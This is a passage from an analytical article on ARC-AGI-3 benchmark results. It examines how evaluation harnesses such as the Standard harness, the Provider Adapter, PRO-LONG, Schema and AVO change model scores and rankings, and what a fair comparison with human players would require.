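| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
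| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra gives both scores for that model. For the other three models, the Standard scores come from Faisal and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score.

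The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the Standard harness but is behind both Astra models with the Provider Adapter. The four models' scores span 31 points in the Standard harness and less than three with the Provider Adapter, where they are too close to the maximum for the test to separate the models well. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

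Fable 5.2 may lose less in the Standard harness because it is better at choosing what to write down, or because the other models depend more on reasoning that their companies normally preserve. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings give some further clues:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
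|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning was switched off. That is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Reasoning before each move mattered a great deal when the model kept little information from earlier moves, but hardly at all when it kept more.

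In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why, but a model without private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If Astra wrote little private reasoning at the no-reasoning setting, preserving it cannot account for most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7%. How the Provider Adapter handles the rest of the history probably matters a lot too.

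Better memory also cut the cost of the tests at the medium setting from about $48,000 to about $19,000. Across the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage did this. In the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

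### When the designers know the game

A harness can preserve what a model has learned, but it can also contain what its designers learned about the games. For example, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

The Duke harness's designers had worked with a small set of public games. Designers who have seen several games can learn, for example, which objects tend to matter, which mistakes models make and what kind of plan works, and put these lessons into the instructions or tools. The model no longer has to discover them, so part of its score reflects the designers' knowledge. In a game where those lessons don't apply, the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

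The contrast between tr87 and bp35 fits this explanation but does not prove it. bp35 is also hard for people, and the Duke harness was mostly general tools for reading, searching and running code, which contain no facts about tr87. A better test would compare games of similar difficulty, only some of which the designers had seen.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model using knowledge it didn't gather itself. An agent using GPT-5.6 finished all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100 and wrote manuals as it played. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 with the help of those manuals. A model that reads a manual for a game doesn't have to explore it in the same way, so Flash's score is weak evidence of its ability to learn a new game. But it does show that Flash could use written knowledge to play very well. By contrast, in the text adventures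 of 2025, even the best model failed to finish most games when given hints.

### PRO-LONG

PRO-LONG, the system with which Fox and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-5.6's results over several games of NetHack, keeps a complete record of play, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. After every move, the harness records the level, the attempt, the score, the model's plan, the move and the resulting screen in a text file. The model can search the file or write Python programs to analyse it. The model's instructions are only about 30 lines long.

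Fox and colleagues compared it with an agent that had the same coding tools and could write its own notes but had no log. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. They then took tools away from GPT-5.5 to see what made the log useful:

| Log | Tools | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| No | all | 24.0% |
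| Yes | reading only | 23.1% |
| Yes | reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | all, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 did no better with a complete log that it could only read than with all the tools and no log. A log can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the model needs a way to find the few that matter. Once it had the log, its own notes added little. When Fox and colleagues deleted all its other files after every call, its score fell by only half a point, while the score of the agent without a log fell by about four points.

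The benefit depended on the game. In cd82, the current screen shows most of what the player needs, and GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 with the log wrote a program that predicted how both blocks would move, then searched for routes, some more than 50 moves long. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

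Results varied a lot even with the same weights and harness. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% across five runs of each game, and 60.1% when only the best run of each was counted. A single score may therefore not show that a model can play a game well, and a best-of-five score may not show how often it fails.

ARC Prize also gave GPT-6 Astra the PRO-LONG harness. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote one for combat, one for guards that move, and one to check its predictions against the real screen. In harder games, it built small libraries of such programs. Nobody had given Astra these programs, so they reflect its own understanding of the game much more than the designers'. But once a program has calculated a route, the model only has to follow it. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

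### Schema and AVO

Harnesses that add a method of play can raise scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as code, test the code against earlier moves and use it to plan. This gives three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games:

| Harness | Sol's score |
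|---|---|
| ARC Prize's common harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

For Schema's score, Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The other scores apparently lack this advantage, but a second attempt is unlikely to account for most of the 57-point gap. Sol evidently had much of the ability it needed to understand the games, but used it well only when the harness made it test its ideas systematically.

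NVIDIA originally made AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Its main agent has a lasting memory and repeatedly plans, makes a change and tests the result. A supervisor watches the work and steps in if progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA (2026) kept the agent and replaced only the task-specific tools and tests.

NVIDIA reports that AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. The 100% is for the public games, but the 30% matches the score that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for the semi-private games. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at its high reasoning setting, because it did not have time to test the maximum. The 70-point difference therefore reflects a change of games, and possibly of reasoning setting, as well as the effect of AVO. NVIDIA would have to run Opus 5 with and without AVO on the same games to isolate that effect.

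AVO also shows that Chollet's rule is hard to apply. NVIDIA did not design the agent to solve ARC-AGI-3, but it wrote tools to connect the agent to the games. Such tools can only pass on moves and screens, or they can also contain useful knowledge about how the games work. Testers have to read the code to find out which, because tools of either kind could be labeled "general-purpose".

### The model alone or the whole system

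The best argument for a common minimal interface is that it keeps other people's work from affecting the score. If two models receive the same information and neither has special software, the one that scores higher is probably the better model. The interface also tests an important ability, because a model in the Standard harness has to recognise which facts it will need later and write them down clearly, as in Earthborne Rangers.

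But no interface is completely neutral. OpenAI trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes this reasoning tests Sol under conditions it was not trained for. A low score may then mean that the model cannot learn the game, or that it learned the game and then lost what it had learned. Astra's scores show that the second explanation can be true even when the Standard score is below 20%.

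OpenAI prefers to test models with the settings that people actually use, which is better for someone who wants to know what a product can do. A high score also shows that the model can gather enough knowledge during play and act on it. But the score doesn't show how much the company's memory software contributed. Companies may also keep improving that software, so a rise in scores over several months may not come from better models alone.

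Reporting both scores seems best, because the difference between them helps identify a model's weakness. If a model scores low in the Standard harness and high with the Provider Adapter, its main problem is keeping what it learns. If it scores low in both, it probably has trouble learning the game or planning. Scores from harnesses such as Schema belong in a separate category, since they show what a model can do when somebody else supplies part of the method.

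### What a fair comparison with people needs

ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to give people and AI systems the same procedure, so that no one benefits from extra information. Neither harness fully does this. People can remember most of what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model in the Standard harness has only what it wrote down. The Provider Adapter is much closer to the human test conditions in this respect.

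By contrast, tools bias the comparison in favour of a model that uses PRO-LONG, because the human testers could not run code. Even without tools, a model may be able to look up the exact coordinates of an object on an earlier screen, which few people could recall.

Testers could compare people and models under two matching conditions. In one, people would play from memory, and models would keep their reasoning but have no code. In the other, both would have notes, a full recording of their play and Python. Programmers would probably benefit more from Python than other people would, so testers would need to decide whether to compare models with typical people or with skilled users of the same tools.

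They would also have to decide what to count as cost. ARC Prize's payments mostly covered the human testers' time, and it estimates that the energy their brains used on each game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.
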